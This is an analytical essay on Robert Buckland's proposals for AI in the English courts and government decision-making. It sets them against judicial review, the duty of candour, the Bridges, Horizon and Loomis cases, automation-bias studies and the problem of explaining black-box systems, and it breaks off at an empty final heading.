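# Robert Buckland on AI accountability, transparency and the rule of law

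## Buckland's work on AI and the legal ideas behind it

Sir Robert Buckland is a British barrister and former Conservative politician who served as Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts of England and Wales, from 2019 to 2021. Since 2023 he has written and lectured on how far courts and government departments should rely on artificial intelligence (AI). He bases his argument on the rule of law, the principle that accountable people exercise public power under known rules and subject to independent courts. In his view, AI is compatible with that principle only if a person is accountable for each decision, someone can explain it, and anyone it affects can challenge it before a human.

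Buckland has dealt with the courts as a barrister, a part-time judge and a minister. The biographical note in Inner Temple's *The Social Context of the Law* (2024) records that he joined the Bar in 1991, practised for nearly 20 years, mainly in criminal cases, and became a part-time judge of the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, in 2009. According to Joseph (2023), in *UK MP Sir Robert Buckland on His Concerns*, he was Solicitor General, one of the government's senior legal advisers, from 2014 to 2019. As Lord Chancellor he oversaw the courts' move online during the Covid pandemic, when remote hearings rose from about 500 a week to more than 20,000.

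After leaving office, Buckland became a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and then a visiting professor at the London School of Economics. He also works for two law firms, Payne Hicks Beach and DAC Beachcroft. DAC Beachcroft has many insurance clients that already use AI to assess applications and claims. He wrote a submission to the Leveson Review, an official inquiry into the criminal courts, with William Rees of Palantir, a company that sells AI systems to governments. The submission states that Buckland has no affiliation with Palantir. It also cites Palantir's own platform as evidence of what AI can do, which is a reason for caution about its promise of results within about twelve weeks.

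### From warnings to early deployment

Buckland's first substantial statement on AI, *Robert Buckland Lecture to Swindon Philosophical Society* (2023), given on 21 April, mostly raised concerns. He said that work on making AI more powerful was moving faster than work on alignment, the effort to make it act in line with human aims. He admitted that he had asked many questions without yet having the answers.

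In *Countries must act now over ethics of artificial intelligence*, published in The Times on 29 June, Buckland (2023) proposed that lawyers and judges disclose their use of AI, and that AI never have the final say on matters such as criminal guilt, prison sentences or the care of children. He was already willing to let AI decide some cases, but wanted informed consent from the parties, verification of any factual output and a right of appeal to a human.

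*AI, Judges and Judgement*, the first of Buckland's two Harvard papers, followed in late 2023. It opens with the attractions of AI, chiefly speed, cost and consistency, but is mostly about what could go wrong. Buckland traces bias to four sources: the data, the translation of law into code, deliberate misuse by governments or companies, and the way judges respond to a machine's advice. He calls the arrival of AI judges "probably inevitable" and sees that as a reason to find their weaknesses beforehand. He left remedies to a second paper.

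On 19 February 2024, on a panel at the Inner Temple, his professional society, Buckland called AI a "co-pilot" for human decision-makers. He predicted that hallucinations, the false statements and invented cases that language models produce, would be cured and that lawyers would not be worrying about them in two years' time. His own later comments suggest the prediction was wrong. In *Why AI must be our partner, not our replacement*, an undated interview with Ludlow and Rodney for the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde, apparently from late 2025, he said that lawyers were "increasingly getting into trouble" over hallucinations and misinformation.

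Buckland's tone on adopting AI was becoming more urgent. While still an MP, he told an insurers' event that "failing to act" on AI in the courts would be the wrong choice and would have dire consequences (Insurance Post, *AI and automation must come to the civil courts*). At Harvard Law School on 20 November 2024, he suggested speeding up sentencing through "augmented decision-making", in which software supplies analysis and recommendations (Harvard Law Today, *Justice is not justice if it is a desiccated calculating machine*). In a speech on regulation on 28 January 2025, he surveyed the European Union's AI Act, President Trump's repeal of his predecessor's AI order and several international declarations, and concluded that the legal profession could not wait for governments to act.

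The second Harvard paper, *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (Buckland, 2025), appeared in May 2025. Its purpose, unlike the first paper's, is to prepare for the "widespread deployment" of AI in the courts. Buckland writes that the justice system has "neither the luxury of time nor of choice". He offers six rules for using AI and sorts cases into four tiers, from wholly human to fully automated.

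Delay and competition are the two pressures behind the change. He put the Crown Court backlog at over 60,000 cases in the first paper, over 70,000 in the second, and almost 80,000 by October 2025. If private services settle disputes cheaply and fast, he expects many people to accept automated decisions and leave the state's courts. That would also deprive the common law of the public judgments in ordinary disputes through which it develops.

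Buckland also assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work, will arrive within a decade. He concludes from this that present faults such as hallucination should no longer determine how quickly reform proceeds. This reasoning works for long-term planning but much less well for the Leveson submission, annexed to the same paper, because a court that installs a system in twelve weeks gets a system with today's faults. The paper itself cites a Stanford study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated about 18% of the time.

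He brought the two papers together in the Reader's Lecture at the Inner Temple on 8 October 2025 (Inner Temple, *Reader's Lecture Night*, 2025). There, in *The Future of AI in the Justice System*, Buckland said the first paper had concluded that AI should assist human judges, not replace them. His summary is more definite than the paper, whose conclusion contains no such rule, only a promise of a later framework.

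He has since addressed the large volume of AI-written material reaching the courts from outside. On 28 September 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reported his view that AI has changed the "economics of litigation".

### What the law offers a person who is refused

Buckland's safeguards rely on five legal ideas that are easy to confuse. Suppose a government department refuses a woman's claim for disability benefit because it thinks she can walk further than she says.

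She first needs to know why, so that she can see whether there is anything to dispute, and a duty to give reasons obliges the department to tell her. English law imposes this duty only where statute or, in some cases, fairness requires it. Juries never give reasons. In his April 2023 lecture, Buckland wondered whether explaining every judgment was desirable. He repeated the advice of Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century Lord Chief Justice, to a soldier about to dispense justice in a colony: "Decide promptly, but never give any reasons." Two years later, he called for AI systems used in court to provide explanations in plain language.

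If the woman thinks the department decided her claim wrongly, she wants an appeal. An independent tribunal can reconsider it from the start, hear her describe a bad day, and award the benefit itself.

Judicial review is narrower. The court examines whether the department applied the right test, took account of her evidence and followed a fair procedure, as the law requires. A judge who finds the refusal harsh but lawful must let it stand. If the refusal was unlawful, the department must usually decide again, and it may lawfully refuse her a second time. Courts generally expect people to use any available appeal first, so judicial review matters most where no appeal exists or where the complaint concerns a policy or computer system behind thousands of refusals.

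In the second Harvard paper, Buckland illustrates this with a case about facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because the force had not first assessed its possible effect on minority communities, as equality law required. The court did not have to decide whether facial recognition was a good idea. The police later carried out the assessments, and in 2025 Buckland passed signs in Cardiff announcing the cameras.

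The duty of candour applies in judicial review. Once the woman brings her case, the department must disclose fully and fairly the facts and reasoning behind the refusal, including what its letter left out. The letter might have said only that the evidence of limited mobility was insufficient. The department may then have to disclose that a program scored her claim and that the official looked only at that score. Buckland, who also uses benefit awards as an example, warns that if a machine makes the decision and nobody can explain its output, the department has nothing useful to disclose.

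Finally, open justice is the principle that courts work in public and anyone can inspect their decisions and reasons. It applies to the court but not to the benefits office, so the original refusal remains private between the woman and the department. But if she wins in open court, other claimants and their advisers can learn what went wrong.

Buckland's present reliance on judicial review seems slightly at odds with his position in government. In a speech on judicial review at University College London on 17 June 2021, he called for "balance" between Parliament and the courts. Jones (2021) replied in *Calls for the courts to narrow their remit are deeply troubling* that judges had no systemic tendency to overplay the rule of law. A minister may reasonably want limits on judicial review and still think it vital as a check on machines. But the narrower the courts' power to review, the less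 protection judicial review can provide under his AI proposals.

### Rules, and the judgement of Solomon

To work out which decisions a machine could properly make, Buckland starts from a distinction he takes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Determinative judgement applies a clear, general rule to known facts. Reflective judgement weighs a particular situation for which no rule supplies the answer, and it draws on experience of other people. In the benefit claim, deciding whether the woman applied before the deadline takes determinative judgement, while deciding whether to believe her account of her pain takes reflective judgement.

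Buckland uses the biblical story of King Solomon as an illustration. Two women claimed the same baby, and the king proposed to cut it in half. One woman begged him to give the child to her rival to save its life, while the other accepted the division. Solomon gave the child to the first woman. He had no rule requiring him to set the test or telling him how to interpret the replies. Buckland sees the judgment as an assessment of credibility, resting on "a shared understanding of basic human emotions".

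Buckland changed what he meant by "practical" judgement in 2023. In April he used it for the human assessment of a witness. By June, in The Times, he used it for the opposite, applying universal concepts to hard facts, and he kept that sense on the 2024 panel. "Determinative", the term used in the first Harvard paper and the 2025 lecture, is a clearer name for this second sense.

He is also unsure what kind of machine suits the rule-bound cases. The first paper proposes discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does. But a spam filter learns from past examples and applies no stated rule, so it can pick up any bias in them. On the panel he preferred a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions taken from the official sentencing guidelines. A decision tree fits his idea of determinative judgement far better and, as he pointed out, needs no historical data.

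Even simple rules can be less mechanical to apply than they look. Buckland cites an experiment in which programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets because each programmer had made different assumptions about what the law required. A routine charge can also turn out to be a hard case. The second paper gives the hypothetical example of a young shoplifter whose file shows neglect and mental health problems. Somebody has to recognise that the case is no longer routine, which takes some reflective judgement.

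Human judges are fallible. The first paper reports that one American judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another granted it to 88%. Such figures make it hard to defend human judges on accuracy alone, and Buckland does not really try. He points out that their decisions are public and open to appeal, and he also argues from trust. He told the 2024 panel that people let PayPal's software settle their eBay disputes but might feel differently if a machine took away their children or their liberty.

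Trust in AI can change, though. In the Saxton Bampfylde interview, Buckland recalls a driverless car in San Francisco that stopped being frightening after a few minutes, and he says that people are not ready for an AI jury "yet". On this reasoning, some decisions may be reserved for human judgement only temporarily.

### Assistive AI and automated adjudication

The other distinction is between assistive AI and automated adjudication. With assistive AI, software gathers, summarises or recommends, and a human makes the decision. An official might read a program's summary of the woman's medical records and then rule on her claim. In automated adjudication, the program itself refuses the claim, even if a person reviews the refusal later.

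Most existing court tools are assistive. They include COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending to help judges decide on bail or sentence. In June 2026 the British government announced more assistive tools, including AI tools for judges, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). The first Harvard paper cites Estonia as an example for automated adjudication, because its justice ministry had explored "robot judges" for claims under €7,000.

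Purely administrative software can also affect outcomes. North Macedonia introduced a system in 2010 to assign cases to judges at random, partly to prevent political interference. A court president was later found guilty of bypassing it and choosing the judges for politically significant cases by hand. The system was not AI, but AI systems can be bypassed in the same way.

Buckland has not settled how far automation should go. The Leveson submission says it would be contrary to the purpose of the justice system for AI to make "any decisions that might impact the outcome of a matter whatsoever". The paper it is annexed to provides for fully automated processing of uncontested parking fines and fixed penalties, and asks whether courts could automate sentences for speeding or an unpaid television licence. The submission had a co-author and dealt with changes that needed no new legislation, which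 may account for its stricter line. But Buckland sided with the paper in his October 2025 lecture. He said that automated adjudication demands "rigorous ethical scrutiny", but that courts should not baulk at introducing it at the earliest opportunity.

Even when a program is labelled "assistive", an official with two minutes for each claim may approve every refusal it recommends, leaving the woman no better off than if the program had decided alone. The Leveson submission tries to prevent this with checkpoints where a human user confirms that they have evaluated the output, applied their own judgement and taken responsibility for the result. But a hurried official can click through a checkpoint without doing any of that.

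## Who answers for a decision that a machine informed

If the hurried official clicks through the checkpoint and the refusal is wrong, the official, the department and the company that supplied the program have all played a part. The woman needs to know which of them is responsible.

Buckland's rule of continuous human oversight requires "a clear chain of human responsibility" and a person who can intervene, however much work the courts hand to AI. He wants regular audits, a clear route of appeal, and human judges to re-examine a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone has appealed. The checkpoints in the Leveson submission place responsibility on the user, and auditors must be able to trace each action back to that person. Buckland calls the opposite "devolve and forget", which means handing work to a computer system and then failing to supervise it.

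Buckland does not address liability. The 2025 paper, which contains his remedies, has no rule for dividing blame between official, department and supplier, or for deciding who compensates the victim. The Leveson submission, written with a supplier's employee, places most of the responsibility on the user, who did not choose the program and may have no say over the caseload. It sets technical standards for the software but does not make the supplier answerable when the software fails. Buckland had noticed part of this problem in 2023, when he complained in the first Harvard paper of an "accountability deficit", because private suppliers use confidentiality clauses to control information about their systems and have no responsibility to help the public discuss them.

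### What the Bridges case settles

English law fills part of the gap by holding the public body responsible. Civil servants normally act in their minister's name, so the woman would bring her judicial review against the Secretary of State, not against the official or the software company. Buckland cites the Court of Appeal's facial recognition ruling, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), which shows that a public body can pass little of that responsibility to its supplier.

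South Wales Police used a program from the technology company NEC to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The Equality Act 2010 required the force to consider beforehand whether this might discriminate. A lower court had ruled for the police, partly because two people, at least one of them an officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" was not enough. People also misidentify strangers, as judges routinely warn juries. The force also could not learn from checking each match whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

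A constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no bias. Yet 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men, though a number of the women's false alerts involved the same two people, whose features were unusually generic. The court's more basic objection was that the constable had figures only for people who had triggered an alert. The system deleted everyone else's data almost at once, so nobody could tell how many women or members of ethnic minorities had walked past the cameras, or work out an error rate for any group.

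NEC's witness said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for the claimant, replied that without those details the police could not tell whether the software was biased. The court thought the secrecy might be understandable, but held that the police had their "own, non-delegable, duty" to check for bias, directly or through independent verification, and had never tried. The ruling is stricter than the one in the American Loomis case, where a supplier's secrecy did not stop a judge from using its risk score.

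A department buying AI therefore needs a contract that lets it, or an independent expert, test the product. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the ruling, along with recent decisions in Canada and the Netherlands, as part of a trend towards making governments, rather than the public, test algorithms that may discriminate.

But Bridges does not go as far as Buckland's chain of responsibility. The court did not find that the software was biased, and the equality duty requires only reasonable steps to look for discrimination. An authority might meet that duty while using a program that was wrong equally often about every group. The claimant won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, and NEC was not a party to the case. A department that loses such a case can try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract, but the woman refused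 a benefit has no contract with the supplier. To get damages from anyone, she would usually need a separate claim, for example in negligence.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

Buckland's gravest example of "devolve and forget" is Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, which the computer company ICL, now Fujitsu, developed in the 1990s. Its bugs made money appear to be missing, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2024 Parliament took the unprecedented step of quashing convictions by legislation. In Buckland's account, the Post Office's leaders made matters worse by insisting that the system worked, and the courts did not get the disclosure that would have exposed its faults. He asks why no suitable expert examined Horizon and its output.

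Part of the answer is a legal presumption. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, advised that it was burdensome and served little purpose. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This is reasonable enough for a simple device, but a sub-postmaster who suspected a fault in Horizon needed its error records as evidence, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled them.

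Buckland ran the Ministry of Justice while the courts were dealing with the Horizon scandal. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Alex Chalk, a junior minister in the department, invited the barrister Paul Marshall to suggest reforms. Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists replied with *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). They proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs and error logs, and prove its reliability if that disclosure was inadequate or revealed a problem.

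The presumption was still in force when Buckland left office that September. In his second Harvard paper, he criticises the courts for admitting computer output without testing it, but does not mention the proposals made to his own department or offer a replacement rule. The ministry ran a call for evidence on the subject from January to April 2025. This did not itself change the presumption, which only Parliament or the courts can replace.

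Horizon also raises a difficulty for Buckland's remedy. People handled these cases at every stage, as auditors, investigators, prosecutors, jurors and judges. But they relied on the same figures, and most of them had no means of testing them. No one had settled in advance who would pay compensation, either. In January 2024, when the government was funding it, Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute.

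### The Single Justice Procedure

Buckland also draws lessons from the Single Justice Procedure, which deals with minor offences such as speeding or not having a television licence. Defendants receive the charge by post. If they plead guilty or do not reply within 21 days, a single magistrate with a legal adviser decides the case from the documents, outside open court and with neither side present. Buckland reports that the procedure received 3,102,392 cases between April 2019 and September 2023, of which 609,164 came through its digital service. He calls it an automated system, although only about a fifth of the cases were digital and a magistrate, not AI, decides them.

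Buckland lists some troubling results. Prosecutors pursued a pensioner with Alzheimer's disease over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. A victim of domestic abuse was fined because her controlling former partner had not insured the car. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, called the procedure "tilted against fairness" and said that prosecutors routinely failed to read defendants' letters of mitigation, which explain their circumstances. Buckland attributes such cases mainly to human failings, including magistrates who did not read the documents or use their discretion, rather than to the system itself.

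This argument has some merit. A magistrate who reads in a letter that a defendant has dementia can take the case out of the procedure and send it to an ordinary hearing. If the letter is in the file and the magistrate does not read it, the failure is the magistrate's own.

But the design makes the failure more likely. Defendants send their letters to the court, usually after the prosecutor has prepared the case, so a prosecutor who would have dropped it may never learn of the illness. In March 2024 the Magistrates' Association, which represents the people Buckland blames, asked for prosecutors to see every plea and letter before the case reached a magistrate. The hearing also takes place without the press, the public, or the defendant or lawyer who could ordinarily point to a letter the magistrate has missed.

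The rail prosecutions are even harder to explain as individual carelessness. For years train companies used the procedure for a type of fare offence it did not legally cover. In August 2024 the chief magistrate ruled the test cases void, in a decision affecting about 74,000 prosecutions. Each case was supposed to have a magistrate and a legal adviser. Since so many people made the same mistake, it is more likely that the procedure gave them little reason to check whether it applied.

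Buckland partly accepts this. He writes in the same paper that fast procedures leave "less opportunity for there to be an enlightened intervention" and more risk that errors compound. In his October 2025 lecture, he said that the procedure had kept human oversight and that, "even then", innocent people had been unaware of their convictions and written mitigation had been ignored. He no longer used the procedure to separate human faults from system faults.

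Buckland wants any AI handling routine offences to flag signs of mental illness or unusual circumstances for a human. This might help, because a program could scan every letter, including those at the end of a long list. But someone still has to act on the flags, and a magistrate with no more time than before may come to treat unflagged files as safe to skip.

### When people check a machine's work

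In his first paper, Buckland worried both about judges who ignore AI and about "unwavering deference" to it. Experiments suggest that deference is a serious concern, but they don't suggest that it is inevitable.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to each give their own assessment of 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

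Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could ignore the advice, yet average accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

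The evidence on officials is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first two, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice. The third used civil servants, who relied little on the algorithm. They may have been unusually wary, because the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

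Reading scans is different work from judging case files, so the percentages for doctors will not apply to judges. In both settings, however, a signature identifies the person responsible without proving that the person checked anything. Buckland's random sampling would be more informative if managers occasionally planted errors, as these researchers did, and counted how many the users caught.

Another of Buckland's safeguards could make judges defer to AI more. To stop them relying on it, he would require them to give their own reasons alongside its recommendation, "especially when they deviate from it". When judges are short of time, this makes agreeing with the AI less work than disagreeing. Requiring equally full reasons in both cases would be safer.

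### Who would watch the systems

Buckland imagines an AI system for bail that reduces the number of people held before trial, but mainly helps defendants from affluent areas because it gives weight to a steady job and a fixed address. A judge who reviewed its recommendations one at a time could miss this pattern, so Buckland proposes several bodies to supervise AI across the courts. Some of these now have rough counterparts.

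| Buckland's proposal | What it would do | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Joint board of judges, lawyers and technologists | Review and monitor AI systems used in the courts | The judiciary's steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI |
| Chief AI Officer for the criminal courts | Work inside the courts, report to senior judges and ministers, and influence what the courts buy | The Ministry of Justice's Chief AI Officer |
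| AI Justice Impact Unit | Study how AI-driven decisions affect different communities and recommend changes | None among the bodies Buckland describes in the ministry's plan |

The Impact Unit is the most original of these, since it would combine statistics with interviews of defendants and lawyers to find out why a disparity had arisen. But it could only recommend changes. Elsewhere Buckland says legal experts should approve significant changes to a system before they take effect, yet he gives no body an express power to switch a system off. This is a serious omission because Australia's Robodebt scheme, which he cites, wrongly pursued benefit recipients for years. He also asks who would appoint the members of a related data ethics board and how long they would serve, but answers neither question.

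The Chief AI Officer proposed in the Leveson submission would have a conflict of interest. The officer would oversee the ethics of buying and using AI while also building credibility through "early, tangible successes". Someone whose standing depends on a project's success is poorly placed to decide whether to stop it. The submission also provides for a separate judge-led oversight committee, which would be better placed to make that decision.

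The Ministry of Justice published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In his lecture that October, Buckland welcomed its commitments to rigorous testing, clear accountability and AI that supports human judgement without replacing it. He noted that the ministry had created a Chief AI Officer, a Justice AI Unit and a steering group spanning several departments. The ministry's projects included a chatbot to help separated parents settle arrangements for their children, a much more limited role than deciding cases. The courts service, HMCTS (2026), has since promised that AI will not replace "people or judicial decisions", and is exploring its use for transcription, summaries, search and anonymisation.

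Ministers cannot simply extend their own rules to judges. When an MP asked what the government was doing about judges' use of AI, the justice minister Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, replied that the judiciary was constitutionally independent and had its own policies. Judges first issued guidance on AI in December 2023. The latest version, announced in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), expands the warnings about bias and hallucination and includes a reminder to judges not to put private information into public AI tools. It also makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of whatever they put before the court, in a passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*.

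On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, went further with the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which permits AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no access to the web. The steering group must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before any new product goes ahead, which gives it more control than Buckland's joint board, which would only review and monitor.

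The statement's position on responsibility is close to that of the Leveson submission. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judge "remains fully accountable". Judges have been piloting AI for summaries and chronologies, but the only sure way to verify a summary is to read what it summarises, which uses up much of the time saved. The pilots did test how much human checking the tools need, but given the Crown Court backlog, judges will be under pressure to do less checking.

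People generally cannot sue judges over their decisions, so for a judge who approves a faulty summary, being "fully accountable" mainly means giving reasons in public and having a higher court correct the result. The judges' statement does not apply to officials in a benefits office, who do not work in public. If an official approves a faulty summary of the woman's medical records, the department must answer for it, but only if she challenges the refusal or someone inside the department finds the mistake.

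## Black boxes, explanations and the duty to give reasons

If the woman challenges the refusal, her lawyer will ask why the program gave her claim a low score, and the department may be unable to answer. In his first Harvard paper, Buckland gives three possible reasons for this, which he takes from the American researcher Jenna Burrell. The supplier may keep its method secret to protect its business. The people using the program may lack the technical skill to understand it and may, for instance, mistake a correlation for a cause. Or the program may work so differently from human reasoning that even experts cannot follow it, a problem Buckland associates mainly with deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation.

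A better contract can deal with secrecy, and training or an expert witness can make up for a lack of skill, but none of these does much about the mismatch.

Buckland's main example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built by Northpointe, had rated Eric Loomis as likely to reoffend, and the judge considered the score when sentencing him to six years. Loomis objected that he could not examine the method behind the score. The court upheld the sentence, partly on the condition that such scores not be the determining factor. One justice added that sentencing judges should record how they used the tool and what its strengths and limitations were.

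Loomis's problem was secrecy, and Northpointe could have solved it by disclosing the method. But disclosure to one defendant would probably not have revealed the fault that made COMPAS notorious. ProPublica journalists compared many defendants' scores with their later behaviour. Among defendants who did not reoffend, white people were half as likely as people of colour to have a high-risk score. They found this without seeing the formula, and no explanation of a single score would have shown it.

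Even a simple system can be a black box. Australia's Robodebt scheme assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly through the year, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work. The arithmetic was simple, but people could not follow it because the debt notices did not clearly explain it, and the government left them to prove that they owed nothing.

### Human judges are opaque too

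Buckland raises the objection that human judges can also be black boxes, since a judge may not reveal how he or she chose between two ideas of fairness. He cites a study in which judges were more lenient after a meal, an influence no judge would mention in a judgment. He replies, as he does about inconsistent judges, that judges' decisions are public and open to review.

The reply works well for judges. An appeal court considers whether the judge's stated reasons can support the decision, not what went on in the judge's head. It would be odd to demand a full account of what caused a machine's decision when nobody expects one from a judge. A lawyer can also put a weak point to the judge during the hearing and get a response.

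It works less well for the benefits office, where an official decides in private. Buckland also notes that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. He cites with approval a House of Lords committee that opposed deploying any high-impact system without a "full and satisfactory explanation", but he does not say how much accuracy he would give up for one.

### Does candour require a system that explains?

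In his second paper Buckland turns his warning about candour into an argument for explainable systems in government. It has four steps:

1. A person challenging a public decision needs to know the rationale for it.
2. The duty of candour requires the public body to disclose that rationale.
3. If a black box made the decision, the public body has no rationale to disclose.
4. Public bodies must therefore use systems that can explain their decisions.

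The conclusion does not follow from candour alone. Candour requires a department to disclose what it has and what it knows, but not to have reasons or to buy software that produces them. The department would be perfectly candid if it handed over the woman's score, the supplier's manual and the test results, and admitted that nobody knew why the score was low.

A duty to give reasons would have to come from statute or fairness. In *Doody* (1993) the House of Lords ruled that the Home Secretary had to tell life prisoners what minimum term the judges had recommended, and why he had departed from it. Fairness required this because the prisoners could not otherwise tell whether he had made a mistake. But Lord Mustill said there was no general legal duty to give reasons. The woman has a statutory right to them, but someone refused under a scheme without that right would have to persuade a court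 that fairness required them.

The duty to inquire may support Buckland's conclusion better than candour does. It comes from the 1970s *Tameside* case, in which the Education Secretary ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. He had not found out whether the council's plan to keep its grammar schools could work, and he lost. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies heavily on AI must likewise make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. On that view, a department that admitted knowing nothing about its scoring program would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

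The test is lenient, however. Courts mostly leave public bodies to decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, doubts whether this is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about the tool becomes more important as officials rely on it more. Even on that view, the duty leads public bodies to use well-tested systems, and a black box with an excellent record might satisfy it.

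Data protection law comes closer to what Buckland wants. Since 5 February 2026 people have had a right to information about significant decisions that a machine makes on its own using personal data. They can also make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply once a human has been meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome, so the department has an incentive to call its official's involvement meaningful. A claimant who does not know that a program scored her also has no reason to ask about it. This is common, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

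European Union law now goes further. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a long technical description would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the material contained trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

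The ruling does not bind English courts, though they may take account of it. Under it, the customer gets an explanation without first having to sue, which the duty of candour cannot give her. The reference to principles "actually applied" also rules out a plausible explanation composed afterwards.

### Calibrated transparency and the fear of gaming

Buckland also worries that lawyers will manipulate a system once they understand it. If a sentencing program favours people with jobs and community ties, lawyers may tell their clients to get a job and join community groups shortly before the hearing. He imagines two people facing similar drug charges, where one submits a long apology and a rehabilitation plan and gets a lighter recommendation than the other, who maintains his innocence. Courts might no longer be able to tell real remorse from a coached performance, and people from cultures that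 discourage public displays of emotion could be at a disadvantage.

Defendants in English courts can already adapt their behaviour to published criteria. The official sentencing guidelines are public and list remorse as a mitigating factor, so defence lawyers advise their clients accordingly. If a defendant takes a job or starts drug treatment because the guidelines reward it, that step is real whatever the motive. Gaming is a greater danger when a program measures something superficial, such as the length of an apology, and the designers should then change what it measures.

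Buckland's solution is calibrated transparency. Judges and lawyers would get a detailed breakdown of the system's reasoning, while defendants and the public would get a simpler account of the main factors. But he also wants every level published, in keeping with open justice, so any lawyer who wanted to game the system could read the detailed version. Different levels would help different readers understand a decision, but they would not stop lawyers from gaming the system. In the Saxton Bampfylde interview, he suggested that the fuller explanation might be available to "the participants", which would keep it from the public but not from the lawyers he is worried about.

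Buckland offers other defences against gaming. Having the system consider behaviour over a longer period might expose some defendants who put on good behaviour at the last minute, but it would mean collecting more information about defendants. Regularly changing the weights, the numbers that determine how much each factor counts, is harder to justify. Two people who committed the same offence in the same circumstances could get different recommendations in March and June, although the law had not changed. Buckland recognises this danger elsewhere in the same paper, warning that rapid corrections for bias could make outcomes inconsistent.

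Keeping the new weights secret would create a further legal problem. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by publishing one policy on detaining foreign prisoners before deportation while applying a harsher, secret one. People need to know the policy officials are applying so that they can argue about how it applies to them. A court could well take the same view of the weights in a benefits program. If the department published each change, lawyers could adapt to it.

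Buckland's strangest suggestion is to add small random variations to the explanations, so that they are accurate on average but nobody can work out the exact method from them. He borrows the idea from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. That works because readers of the statistics care about the total, whereas someone appealing a decision cares about their own case. If a department tells them that their medical report counted for more than it did, they may spend the appeal attacking the wrong evidence. A deliberately inaccurate explanation would also be difficult to reconcile with the duty of candour.

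Buckland's use of "open source" is similarly confusing. The term normally means that anyone can inspect the code. He says the systems' open-source nature would allow "continuous scrutiny" by a diverse community of experts. A few pages later he explains that he means a "quasi-open-source" process, with access limited to an interdisciplinary commission until it has validated the system. He does not say what anyone else could see after that.

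In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019), Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had already proposed a version that would help a challenger more. An expert commission would examine commercially sensitive code in confidence, invite public comments and publish its reports as fully as possible. A claimant could also obtain the code through a confidentiality ring, which limits access to named people, and the court could ask the commission for a neutral report. Sales admitted that hearing rival experts on the code would be slow, expensive and alien to judicial review.

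### The Legal AI Explainer

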